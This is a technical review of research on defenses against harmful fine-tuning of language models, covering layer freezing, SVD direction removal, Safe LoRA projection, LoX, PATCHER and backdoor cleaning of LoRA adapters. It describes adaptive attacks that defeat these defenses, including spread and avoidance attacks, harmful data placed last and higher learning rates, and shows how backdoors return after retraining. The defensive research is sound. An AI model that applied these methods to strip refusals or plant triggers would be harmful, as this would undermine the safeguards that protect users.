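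In a control experiment, freezing the top 18 layers of Llama instead of the bottom 18 preserved only 16–24% of refusals after five harmful examples, so the position of the frozen layers mattered with that many examples. The same control gave weaker support for the method on Yi-1.5-9B. After ten examples, freezing the chosen layers kept refusal at 85–93%, while freezing layers at the other end kept it at 80–87%.

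The side-by-side measurement suggests why the freeze failed at 100 examples. When Lee and colleagues repeated it on the Llama model attacked with layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusal returned at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. With layers 0 to 23 frozen, it returned at about layer 29 or 30. Training had produced the same loss of refusal by changing higher layers. On the other models, refusal also returned above the frozen layers, though usually by a smaller margin. An attack therefore does not necessarily have to change the layers where a defender could restore refusal after an earlier attack.

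Freezing even more layers gave mixed results. On four of the six models, an attacker who could train only the last layer still cut refusals to 13% or less. OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept refusing 90–96% of requests under the same restriction. With only the last layer trainable, a customer could presumably teach the model much less too.

The refusal rate also somewhat understates how well the freeze worked. Across the six models, after 100 harmful examples, the share of answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% without the freeze to 30% with it. Many of these answers repeated the request and remarked that it was illegal. With the freeze, the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63% on OLMo-2-13B, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% on Llama.

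The freeze gives some protection to an honest customer whose data accidentally includes a few harmful examples. When five of 100 training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama model refused 74–92% of harmful requests and still learned the harmless task, while the unfrozen model refused 0–10%. With 15 harmful examples, the frozen model's refusal rate fell to 8–14%, so an attacker can weaken the protection by raising the share of harmful examples.

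An earlier layer-freezing method called SPPFT had looked better in its developers' tests, which used backdoored or ordinary instruction data. Lee and colleagues froze the layers those developers recommend in four models and trained the rest on harmful answers. The models' final refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, and the researchers could not distinguish the result for any model from that of freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

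### Removing the strongest directions of an update

A defender who receives an already fine-tuned model cannot freeze anything, but can subtract the original weights to recover the update and then remove part of it. Lee and colleagues tested a simple version that needs no knowledge of the attack data. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, writes any update as a sum of separate directions of change, ordered by strength:

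ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each s is the strength of one direction, u gives the output it affects, and v gives the input it responds to. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such terms in each matrix it changes. The repair deletes the two strongest terms.

After short attacks that adapted only the attention matrices (the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens), deleting the two strongest directions of the update brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% on four models. Deleting two random directions never brought it above 26%. The repaired models did not become overcautious, refusing on average 0.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, compared with 3.5% for the originals. But deleting two random directions usually removes less of the update than deleting the two strongest, so this comparison cannot establish whether the strongest directions have a special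 connection to refusal or simply account for most of the change.

How well the repair worked depended on the attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the initial attack, 74% when the attacker adapted more of each layer's matrices, and 35% when the attacker also trained for longer. Ordinary customers routinely make both choices for reasons unrelated to safety.

Lee and colleagues then wrote two attacks that assume the attacker knows the defender will delete the two strongest directions. One, called the spread attack here, spreads the update's energy more evenly across its directions. If a rank-16 update were perfectly even, any two directions would hold 2/16, or 12.5%, of its energy. The spread attack reduced the top two directions' share to 14.9%, compared with about 60% for an ordinary attack, so deleting them left about 85% of the update's energy in place.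 After the repair, the model refused nothing in any of the three runs, and Llama Guard classified 94–98% of its answers as unsafe.

The other, an avoidance attack, trained the model to lose its refusals without relying on the two directions that the repair deletes. It did much worse, failing to remove the refusals at all in one of three runs. In the other two, the repair brought refusal back to 72% and 94%. Lee and colleagues also tried a version aimed at a stronger repair that deletes four directions. In the single run they report, the model kept refusing at its original rate of 96%. Knowing the defense did not guarantee a successful attack, but many more attempts would have to fail before the repair looked secure.

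Deleting four directions restored refusal to 98–100% on nine adapters trained on mixtures of harmful and harmless data. But the strong directions can also carry what the model learned for the customer's task, so deleting them can hurt performance on it. The smallest number of deletions that repaired an adapter ranged from one to four. When Lee and colleagues deleted only that many from each, the models kept 98% of their improvement at predicting reference answers but only 28% of their improvement in word overlap when they wrote answers themselves. A defender could report either figure as how much utility the models kept. The spread of the update did not predict how many directions to delete.

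It was also a poor warning sign that the repair would fail. The detector that Lee and colleagues built measures how evenly an update is spread, using the participation ratio:

(s₁² + s₂² + …)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …)

Two equally strong directions give a ratio of 2, and sixteen give 16. Dividing by the rank gives a score of at most 1. They calibrated the detector on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, with a threshold meant to flag no more than 5% of them. Of 14 attacks that defeated the two-direction repair, the detector flagged three. All three were spread attacks, which scored about 0.97, while no harmless adapter exceeded 0.554. Weakening the spread did not hide these attacks, as their score never fell below 0.80 over a roughly 300-fold range of settings. The detector missed ten ordinary fine-tunes and one avoidance attack. On this model, it was good at exposing the most deliberate attack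 but nearly useless for failures caused by ordinary fine-tuning, which were much more common in the sample.

### Projection compared with simple shrinkage

*Safe LoRA*'s original tests left open whether projection works because it keeps safe directions or because it makes the update smaller. Lee and colleagues ran the missing control on Llama-3.1-8B. They followed *Safe LoRA*'s procedure, with the same matrix V (the chat model's weights minus the base model's) and the same similarity threshold τ. Their main projector was

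C = VVᵀ / s₁(V)²

where s₁(V) is the strength of V's strongest direction. *Safe LoRA* divides VVᵀ by a different number. That affects the size of the corrected update but not which layers fall below the threshold, because cosine similarity ignores length.

With τ set to 1, the method replaces essentially every update with one between 8% and 17% of the original size. The matched control shrinks each original update to the same size without changing its direction. Another comparison projects each update onto random directions, using the same number of directions as the method classifies as safe, but this leaves a larger update than the method does.

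| Correction | Share of the update's size left | Refusal after ordinary attack on more matrices | Refusal after ordinary attack on attention only | Refusal after spread attack | Refusal after avoidance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–6% |
| Projection, τ = 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4% | 0% | 2–6% | 82–92% |
| Projection, τ = 0.7 | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% | 94–98% | 94–96% |
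| Projection, τ = 1 | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Shrinkage to the same size as τ = 1 | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Projection onto random directions | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

Projection did clearly better than shrinkage alone against the ordinary attacks, so the directions in V carry some information about safety, at least on this model. This result supports *Safe LoRA*'s reasoning better than the evidence in its own paper does. But shrinkage alone recovered much of the refusal, so without this control the safe directions would have seemed to contribute more than they did.

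Projection and shrinkage did equally well against the spread and avoidance attacks. Lee and colleagues correctly conclude that shrinkage reproduces the repair in these cases, but the comparison was unlikely to show a difference. Both corrections restored refusal to roughly the original model's level, and no method could do much better than that. These attacks also produced smaller updates, averaging about 0.23 in size compared with 0.61 for an ordinary attack on the same matrices, so cutting them to a tenth of their size left very little of them, whatever their direction.

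The result also doesn't show that an adaptive attacker can break projection. Both attackers had prepared for a defender who deletes strong directions, and neither tried to place harmful changes inside the directions that V marks as safe. *Safe LoRA* most needs to be tested against that attack. *CSULoRA* gives some reason to expect a weakness there, since it acknowledges that those directions may be incomplete or entangled with learning unrelated to safety.

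The low thresholds are a more immediate concern, because at τ = 0.5, the default in *Safe LoRA*'s software, projection restored almost no refusal after either ordinary attack. Only full-strength projection did well against both. These attackers trained only on harmful examples, so the test doesn't measure how much useful learning projection removes. A medical adapter cut to a tenth of its size might no longer be useful.

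An outside test of *Safe LoRA* points to similar variation between models. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues applied it to BackdoorUnalign, an existing attack that trains an adapter to make a model comply when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. They projected about half of the adapted layers, and the attack kept a high success rate on every tested model except Qwen. Projection did little harm to safety on prompts without the trigger, where the largest change they mention was from 12% to 14% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The results are discouraging, although this was a static test because the attack's designers had not adapted it to *Safe LoRA*.

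### Defenses that protect only nearby weights

Projection and direction removal act after the harmful training, while other defenses try to prepare the model before release. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) give a general reason to expect these earlier defenses to fail. They classify fifteen methods, including Vaccine and LoX, and argue that each protects the model only within a limited region around its released weights or against a limited kind of attack.

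The clearest case is a method that trains the model to stay safe when its weights or internal activity change slightly. It lowers the worst loss that any allowed change can cause:

max L(θ + δ), over all δ in Δ

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for a possible later change and Δ for the set of changes that the developer considers. The loss L is high when the model stops refusing or loses its general abilities. If Δ contains every change up to length 1, training favors a model that is safe after any of those changes, but it does not constrain the model's behavior after a change of length 3, which an attacker can eventually reach by continuing to train.

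Some other defenses simulate a short harmful fine-tuning run and train the model to refuse, or to become useless, at the end of it. Others scramble the internal activity that harmful text produces, or link harmful learning to a loss of general ability. Zloczower and colleagues argue that in every case the developer can enforce the protection only during their own training. After release, the attacker can keep changing the weights until the protection fails.

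LoX, which exaggerates the weight change that originally made the model safe, is the member of this group most relevant to safety deltas. If the locality argument holds, giving the attacker a larger change to undo should make an attack harder but not impossible. Zloczower and colleagues classify LoX but do not attack it, so this remains a prediction for LoX.

They attacked six of the fifteen defenses: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each defense to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, making 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, an automated judge scored from 0 to 1 how useful the model's answers were to someone making the harmful request, and multiple-choice questions measured general ability.

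An earlier version of the paper, *One Step to the Side*, mainly tested an attack with a modified training objective. The later version keeps the ordinary objective and varies only how long the attacker trains, so that a stronger or specially designed attack cannot explain the results. This is a weak form of adaptation, in which the attacker sees the released model and decides to keep training. That weakness makes the defenses' failures more worrying and any successes less reassuring.

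Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. An increase in every run is not strong evidence against the defenses by itself, because harmful training can be expected to make almost any model a little worse, and the smallest increase was only 0.022. Comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after three passes through the data at the fastest training speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so it made practically no difference which defense the developer had chosen or whether there was one.

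An attacker needs the model to stay useful after the attack, and the defenses differed in whether it did. With Vaccine on Llama-2 at the fastest speed, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while general accuracy rose from 45% to 54%. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, but the model was then of little use because its accuracy had dropped from 46% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

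VAA on Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, is the clearest exception. Its harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But even before any attack, the defended model's accuracy was 43%, compared with 66% for the undefended one, and a developer would hesitate to release a model with that large a loss. Zloczower and colleagues also note that they cannot say whether the result would hold under a longer attack than those they ran.

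Some of the six defenses failed even without an adaptive attacker. In separate runs, Zloczower and colleagues used the attack settings from each defense's original paper, but with a common set of harmful examples. Across three models, the share of harmful answers rose by 57 to 79 percentage points with SDD and by 44 to 68 points with VAA. CTRAP held up well, with increases of 2 to 8 points. Vaccine held up on Llama-2, but on Llama-3.1 the share rose by 64 points. Some of the apparent success of adaptive attacks may therefore come from defenses failing to generalize to other data or models.

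The figures from these separate runs are averages over three random seeds, and the variation between seeds can be as large as the effect. For Vaccine on Qwen3, the average increase was 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 3.7. The 72 main runs used one seed each. Their overall pattern is convincing because it recurs across so many settings, but an individual curve, including VAA's on Zephyr, could look different with another seed.

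### Training against a longer attack

If a defense fails because its developer simulated too short an attack, a longer simulation should help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests this idea with a method called PATCHER. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in its weights, δ. The method then trains the real model to give safe answers both as it stands and with δ added:

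L = αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

L_safe measures how poorly the model reproduces safe answers, and α sets how much weight the attacked version receives. Running a long attack before every training step would be too slow, so PATCHER reuses each δ for many steps.

The paper's theory fits the locality argument quite closely. PATCHER's training signal only approximates the one that would best prepare the model for a real attack, and for small training steps the relative error is at most about

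η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

T_test is the number of steps the real attacker takes, T_train is the number in the simulation, and η is the step size. M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second term, but the first term grows with the number of steps the real attacker takes, even when the simulation is equally long. This is an upper limit on the error, so a large value does not prove that the defense fails, but the guarantee weakens as the attacker trains for longer.

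In the main experiments, on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the attacker could change every weight instead of only an adapter. After an attack with harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary training on safe answers. It was higher still with Vaccine (72.6%) and with TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards* (91.2%).

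The advantage depended heavily on the attacker's data. When the attack used another public dataset, Toxic-DPO, the attack success rate was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER still did better on two other sets of test prompts, but 57.3% of attacks succeeded on one of them. According to the paper, protection also persists when the attacker varies the number of training steps, the number of examples or the share that is harmful. A developer can therefore considerably widen the range of attacks a model resists, which will stop some attackers, but an attacker who can try several datasets and keep the best result has a good chance of getting past the defense.

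A refusal-trained model generally still contains the knowledge it withholds. The experiments make it plausible, but do not establish, that enough training will always bring this knowledge out. Frozen layers, deleted directions and defenses prepared before release all failed against at least one attack, sometimes a very ordinary one. VAA on Zephyr withstood the attacks that researchers tried, as did OLMo-2-13B with a single trainable layer. However, those attacks were limited in length and variety, and both defenses restricted or weakened the model in ways that could matter to honest users.

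### A patch for backdoored adapters

Only one of the adapter-specific defenses covered here was tested against an attack built by its own developers, and it addresses a different problem. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who trusts the base model but has downloaded an adapter from a stranger. The adapter performs its advertised task normally but contains a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt includes a trigger. In their experiments, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

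LoRA-Patch looks for a disturbance in the model's refusal direction. At each layer, it averages the model's internal activity on harmful prompts and subtracts the average on harmless ones. Huo and colleagues found that this direction stayed fairly close to the base model's in a clean adapter and moved further in five backdoored ones. The patch pushes the activity back while the model runs:

h_patched = h + α_b b + α_o o

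Here h is the layer's current activity and b is the base model's refusal direction. The vector o, the part of the adapted model's refusal direction at right angles to b, adjusts the push to the adapter. The two α values set the strength of the push. The patch changes no weights and acts only on the last eight layers. Pushing on the middle layers stopped the backdoor completely but reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics to zero.

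LoRA-Patch lowered the average success rate of five existing backdoor attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 76.8% to 39.0%, but it also reduced accuracy in mathematics by about two points. It helped less on some combinations of model and task, such as Mistral-7B with adapters trained for commonsense questions, where the rate fell only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

Huo and colleagues tested LoRA-Patch against an adaptive attacker who knew which internal signal it uses and trained the backdoored adapter to disturb that signal less. They repeated all five attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without this change. The patch reduced attack success by an average of 55.6% without the change and 21.5% with it, relative to the rate before patching. For BadNets, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, the success rate after patching was 21.2% for the ordinary attacker and 60.6% for the adaptive one.

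Some protection remained for all five attacks, which is more than the two-direction repair achieved against the spread attack. But adapting seems to have had no drawback for the attacker, since the adaptive adapters were about as effective as the ordinary ones before patching and did just as well at mathematics. Huo and colleagues also report results for only one strength of adaptation, so 21.5% is better read as the protection left after a first attempt than as a guaranteed minimum.

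### Safety adapters and merged deltas

No published experiment appears to test a refusal-trained safety adapter, or a safety delta merged as a repair, against an attack designed around it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes LoRA adapters as plug-in safety patches. Its experiments on repeated updates divide 15 known jailbreak methods (ways of wording a prompt to get around refusals) into three groups and introduce one group in each round of training. All of the attacks come from a fixed collection, and the paper leaves open how to build prompt-based attackers that adapt to the patched model.

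The closest evidence on training attacks comes from Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, three defenses that train low-rank adapters under the settings Zloczower and colleagues list. Continued harmful training wore down all three on Llama-3.1. A typical safety adapter is unlikely to do better, since it is not designed to withstand later training as these defenses are. But nobody seems to have measured how much worse it would do, or how much training it would take to wear it down.

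There is even less evidence on merged deltas. *RogueMerge* (2026) describes a malicious update designed to survive merging even when the attacker doesn't know the operator's merging method, its settings or the other components. However, it covers merging task updates in general, not merging a delta that an operator adds to restore refusals.

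## Experiments with further fine-tuning

Several groups have fine-tuned protected models further and measured how much safety remained. In some experiments the fine-tuning is benign, meaning that the data contains no harmful examples and the person running it only wants the model to learn a task. In others it is a deliberate attack that uses examples of the behavior the defense was meant to prevent. A defense can withstand benign fine-tuning and still be easy for an attacker to defeat.

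### Refusals after harmless training

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with safe answers, then on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. After each stage, a judge model scored the models' answers to AdvBench's harmful requests from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful.

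When the safe answers were stock refusals, the harmless training raised the share of harmful answers from 49% to 75% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 24% to 87% on Mistral-7B and from 42% to 80% on Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues suspected that stock refusals are easy to overwrite because they are unlike anything else the model writes. As evidence, they found that a stock refusal produced a gradient in the model's final layer about eight times as large as an answer that engaged with the particular request. They acknowledge that stock refusals are also shorter, so this measurement can't isolate the cause. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists other explanations from earlier work, including that the original model tends to resist alignment.

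NEST, the proposed alternative to stock refusals, trains the model on answers that explain why the request is harmful. After the harmless training, the harmful share was 59% on Qwen, 70% on Mistral and 61% on Llama, all lower than with stock refusals. But the NEST models had started lower, at 29%, 11% and 35%. On Qwen, the harmful share rose by 30 points with NEST and 26 points with stock refusals, so all of NEST's final advantage there predated the harmless training. The rise was clearly smaller with NEST only on Llama, at 26 points against 38.

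A good result immediately after safety training did not predict whether the safety would last. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of Mistral on pairs of better and worse answers, which reduced its harmful share to 0.06%, but the share rose to 75.4% after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions.

In one test that involves safety adapters directly, they took LoRA adapters trained on Llama-3-8B with either stock refusals or NEST answers and continued training them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both adapters lost some safety, and the NEST adapter kept a higher refusal rate. The test covers a customer who trains the provider's own adapter further, but not one who leaves that adapter alone and trains a second one on top.

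The main comparison does not include a model that received the harmless training without prior safety training. Without that model's score, a harmful share of 75% could mean that almost none of the safety training's effect remained or that a fair amount did.

Li and colleagues compared SaLoRA with plain LoRA in their survey of fine-tuning security. SaLoRA stops the customer's adapter from writing to directions linked with refusal. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on harmless data. Afterwards, it refused 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with plain LoRA. Plain LoRA had not reduced refusals, so SaLoRA had no damage to prevent, and most of the improvement would have happened without it.

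When 5% of the training examples were harmful, plain LoRA gave attack success rates of 94% to 96%. SaLoRA lowered them only to 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen. Li and colleagues recommend SaLoRA for preventing accidental damage rather than for defending against a determined attack, which seems right.

### A safety delta applied before fine-tuning

The main evidence on merged deltas comes from LoX, a method that amplifies the original safety change before the customer starts training. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without this amplification after the same later training. The researchers had aligned the models themselves, using either 22,500 or 65,600 human preference examples, and every model started with an attack success rate of zero.

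| Later training data | Llama-2-7B, more alignment data: without and with LoX | Llama-2-7B, less alignment data: without and with LoX | Mistral-7B, more alignment data: without and with LoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (harmless) | 11% and 0% | 47% and 13% | 22% and 10% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 32% and 9% | 69% and 56% | 69% and 66% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 52% and 7% | Not reported | Not reported |
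| Ten examples with no explicitly harmful content | 84.3% and 42.3% | 69.3% and 81.3% | 36.6% and 3.3% |
| PureBad (harmful) | 63% and 9% | Not reported | Not reported |

LoX helped a great deal on the Llama-2 model aligned with more data, and it barely reduced accuracy on GSM8K, which was 36.5% with it and 37.1% without it. It helped much less on Mistral after training on Alpaca, where two-thirds of attacks succeeded with or without it. On the Llama-2 model aligned with less data, LoX made the result worse after training on the ten examples that Qi and colleagues had written to get past moderation tools. Perin and colleagues conclude that LoX works better when the original alignment used more data, which makes sense because LoX can only amplify existing alignment. A developer can't make up for weak alignment by amplifying it more, because too much amplification makes the model produce nonsense.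 Perin and colleagues had to reduce the strength for one of the Mistral models for this reason.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The undefended Llama-2 model with less alignment data had an attack success rate of 33% after GSM8K training in one part of the paper and 47% in another.

LoX's advantage shrank with longer training or a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further at each step. Perin and colleagues trained for six epochs (passes through the data) on two ordinary, harmless datasets, GSM8K and Dolly, each at two learning rates. At the higher rate on GSM8K, the model with LoX was no safer than the undefended one after the first and sixth epochs and less safe after the second. On Dolly, the most helpful version of the LoX model had an attack success rate of 33%, compared with 60% for the most helpful undefended version. That reduction is still useful, but 33%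 is far above the 7% in the main results.

### Retraining a cleaned adapter

The most detailed study of deliberate retraining concerns backdoors. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) asked whether projection removes a hidden behavior from a downloaded adapter or only stops it from appearing. Cleaning a backdoored adapter involves much the same mathematical operation as preserving refusals, but the defender wants to remove a behavior rather than keep one, and can always fall back on deleting the adapter because the base model is clean.

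In their main experiments, Fu and Gao trained rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on a mixture of ordinary technical questions and a few poisoned examples. Each adapter answered normally unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase, in which case it inserted a malicious command.

To clean it, they compared each adapted matrix's output on 12 ordinary prompts with its output on the same prompts after adding a suffix. They found the main direction u in which the outputs differed and removed it from the adapter's output side:

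B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

The cleaning took about five seconds. It cut the rate at which the backdoor fired from 60.4% to 0% on 240 test prompts, which included many variations on the trigger, and from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 prompts built from unseen instructions.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, as suffixes such as "thank you" worked just as well. Fu and Gao's explanation is that multiplying by B stretches any change from a suffix most along B's strongest direction, so nearly any suffix reveals roughly the same u. But the method also removes the strongest direction from a harmless adapter. When they tried it on one that had learned to give short answers, the average length rose from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

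For the retraining test, Fu and Gao merged the cleaned adapter into the base model, attached a new LoRA adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They ran the same test on other repair methods, a clean base model and an adapter trained only on harmless data. The table shows the share of prompts on which the backdoor fired.

| Starting point | Before retraining | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
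|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed from B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier two-sided projection, two versions | 0% | 91.7% and 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| One direction removed from both A and B | 0% | 48.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoored adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained only on harmless data | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
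| Six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Six directions removed, harmless ones added | 0% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

Most figures come from 12 prompts, so 91.7% is 11 prompts and 25% is 3. The 48.7% figure comes from 50 prompts and three runs.

Several pruning methods and a version of LoRA-Patch also returned to between 91.7% and 100% within one epoch. Fu and Gao implemented LoRA-Patch as a permanent edit to B, whereas the original patch does not change the weights, so their result may not apply to the original.

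### Why the removed direction comes back

A LoRA adapter has two factors, A and B. A reduces the layer's input x to a few numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. The projection above changes only B. Since uᵀB′ = 0, the adapter can no longer change the output along u, but A still responds to the trigger as before.

Suppose someone now continues training the same adapter on poisoned examples. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output, and β the adapter's fixed scaling factor. The chain rule gives the gradient for B′ as an average over the examples:

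∇L = β · mean[g(Ax)ᵀ]

Its component along the removed direction is

uᵀ∇L = β · mean[(uᵀg)(Ax)ᵀ]

The projection does not force uᵀ∇L to zero. If fitting the poisoned examples requires more output along u, then uᵀg is not zero, and Ax is not zero either because A still detects the trigger. One training step of size η therefore gives uᵀB_new = −η uᵀ∇L, and the adapter again produces output along u.

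The two-dimensional example from *Safe LoRA* shows how further fine-tuning can restore a component that projection removed. Let u = (1,0) and B = (3,4), so the projection leaves B′ = (0,4). Suppose Ax = 2 when the trigger is present, β = 1, and raising the first output would lower the loss, so g = (−1,0). The gradient for B′ is then (−2,0), and a step of size 0.1 gives (0.2,4), so the first component has started to return. It would have stayed at zero only if Ax had also been zero, which is the reason for projecting A too.

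Fu and Gao measured this gradient on the first training step. It had some component along u in all 168 adapted matrices, as almost any gradient would. The component's size is better evidence, because u accounted on average for 3.5% of the gradient's energy, about 31 times what they calculated for a random direction.

However, this argument doesn't directly explain the results in the table. Those tests merged the adapter first, and merging multiplies B′ and A into a single update, so the new adapter starts with its own A. Fu and Gao show that the head start came from what was left in the merged update. Removing one direction left the trigger's effect on the adapter's output at 58% of its original size. As they removed more directions from both sides over six rounds, the effect fell to 12% of its original size, and the success rate after one epoch of retraining fell from 100% to zero.

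Whether the backdoor returned depended on the direction of the leftover weights, not their overall size. In a matched control, randomly rotating the columns of the backdoored B scrambled the update's directions without changing its size, and the retrained model then behaved like the clean one, at 0% after one epoch. Adding random noise more than doubled the update's size but left the backdoor's directions in place, and the backdoor returned to 100%.

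The same algebra applies to *Safe LoRA*, because its projector multiplies the update BA from the left, which again changes only the output side. Nobody appears to have run this test on it, though. SaLoRA avoids the problem during training because its projection stays in place, but the problem returns once the provider saves the result as an ordinary adapter.

### The clean model as a control

The clean base model had never contained the backdoor, yet two epochs of training on five examples were enough to make the backdoor work on every test prompt. A 100% success rate after two epochs is therefore no evidence that a repair left part of the backdoor behind. The evidence for incomplete removal comes from the first epoch, when the success rate was 100% for the cleaned adapter and 0% for the clean model. Training loss during that epoch also suggests incomplete removal. It averaged 0.40 for the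 cleaned adapter and 2.27 for the clean model, so the cleaned model had much less to learn.

This head start is real but small in practice, since it saves an attacker one pass through five examples. The finding matters more for claims about a repair than for how much the repair hinders an attacker. A result of 0% after projection shows that the backdoor no longer fires, but does not show that it has been removed.

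Fu and Gao's own repair removes six of the adapter's eight directions from both factors. It eliminated the head start, with 0% after one epoch and 100% after two, the same as the clean model. Setting B to zero, which amounts to deleting the adapter, also eliminated the head start. The repair is better than deletion only if it preserves something useful, and there is little sign that it does. Fu and Gao measured a perplexity of 24.1 after the repair and 24.6 with B set to zero, where lower perplexity means the model assigns higher probability to a set of reference answers.

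A second version fills the six empty places with directions from a separate adapter trained on harmless data. This lowered perplexity to 6.5 and delayed the backdoor further, so that it fired on 25% of prompts after two epochs. In the larger test, with 50 prompts and three runs, the rate was 43.3%, compared with 42.0% for the harmless adapter on its own, so the added directions seem to account for nearly all of the extra resistance. This version also requires the defender to have a good harmless adapter for the same kind of task. With one trained on only 100 examples, the rate after two epochs was 81.3%. By the third epoch, the backdoor fired on every prompt in the 12-prompt test, whichever version the defender used.

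Results on other models and triggers were mixed. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, removing six directions made the backdoor slower to learn, but its success rate still reached 100% after one epoch. On Spark-X2.6-4B, removing one direction from B barely worked even before retraining, because the backdoor was spread across all eight directions. When the trigger was a style of sentence instead of a phrase, removing one direction left a 54% success rate. The stronger repairs reduced that to zero, but two epochs of retraining completely restored the backdoor.

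### Training order, rank and learning rate

For refusals, the closest equivalent to the clean model is a model with ordinary safety training and no special defense. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* includes that comparison throughout. Its proposed method, PATCHER, trains the whole model, not an adapter, against a long simulated attack. But the paper also tests how well PATCHER and several other defenses work when the attacker trains with LoRA, and when the order of harmless and harmful data changes.

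All the models in these tests are versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The figures are attack success rates averaged over three sets of harmful prompts. The "higher" learning rate is five times the "lower" one.

| Preparation before release | Harmless, then harmful data | Harmful, then harmless data | LoRA rank 32, lower rate | LoRA rank 32, higher rate | LoRA rank 128, lower rate | LoRA rank 128, higher rate |
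|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 44.5% | 30.2% | 1.3% | 67.5% | 8.9% | 73.9% |
| PATCHER | 30.8% | 21.9% | 0.7% | 61.0% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| Booster | 63.5% | 40.9% | 0.4% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 74.2% |
| Vaccine | 75.5% | 72.6% | 16.5% | 78.7% | 51.0% | 80.9% |
| TAR | 87.7% | 74.8% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Every model was less safe when the harmful data came last, even though the two orders used the same number of harmless and harmful steps. A test that ends on harmless data will therefore make a defense look better than one that ends on harmful data, and an attacker who controls the order can put the harmful data last. The harmless data here was school mathematics, and it seems to have partly undone the harmful training before it. This doesn't contradict the damage that Zhang and colleagues found, because their models had no recent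 harmful training to undo.

Booster, Vaccine and TAR all took more computing time than ordinary safety training and produced less robust models in both orders. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TAR, since the researchers set its training length to match the other methods' budget, whereas they searched for good settings for Vaccine and Booster.

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the choice of defense. With rank-32 adapters, attacks on PATCHER succeeded 0.7% of the time at the lower learning rate and 61.0% at the higher one. Quadrupling the rank at the lower learning rate raised the success rate only to 10.3%. At rank 32 and the lower learning rate, the attack was too weak to distinguish PATCHER from ordinary safety training, against which it succeeded 1.3% of the time. A researcher who tested PATCHER only at those settings could have reported nearly perfect protection.

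The mathematics scores suggest why. After rank-32 LoRA training at the lower learning rate, the PATCHER model solved 16.6% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning. The Vaccine model solved 29.1% after the same LoRA training and was also the least safe. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the model learned little of anything from the file, which would also be a problem for customers with harmless tasks. At the higher learning rate, however, PATCHER had the lowest attack success rate and still scored 19.1% in mathematics, compared with 9.0% for ordinary safety training.

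Other changes to the attack could also change how the methods ranked. When the attacker could change every weight, PATCHER's rate was 4.0% with one optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and 44.9% with another. The researchers also tried four variations on the training objective. In two of them, PATCHER was less safe than ordinary safety training, with rates of 28.1% versus 21.3% in one and 42.1% versus 40.7% in the other.

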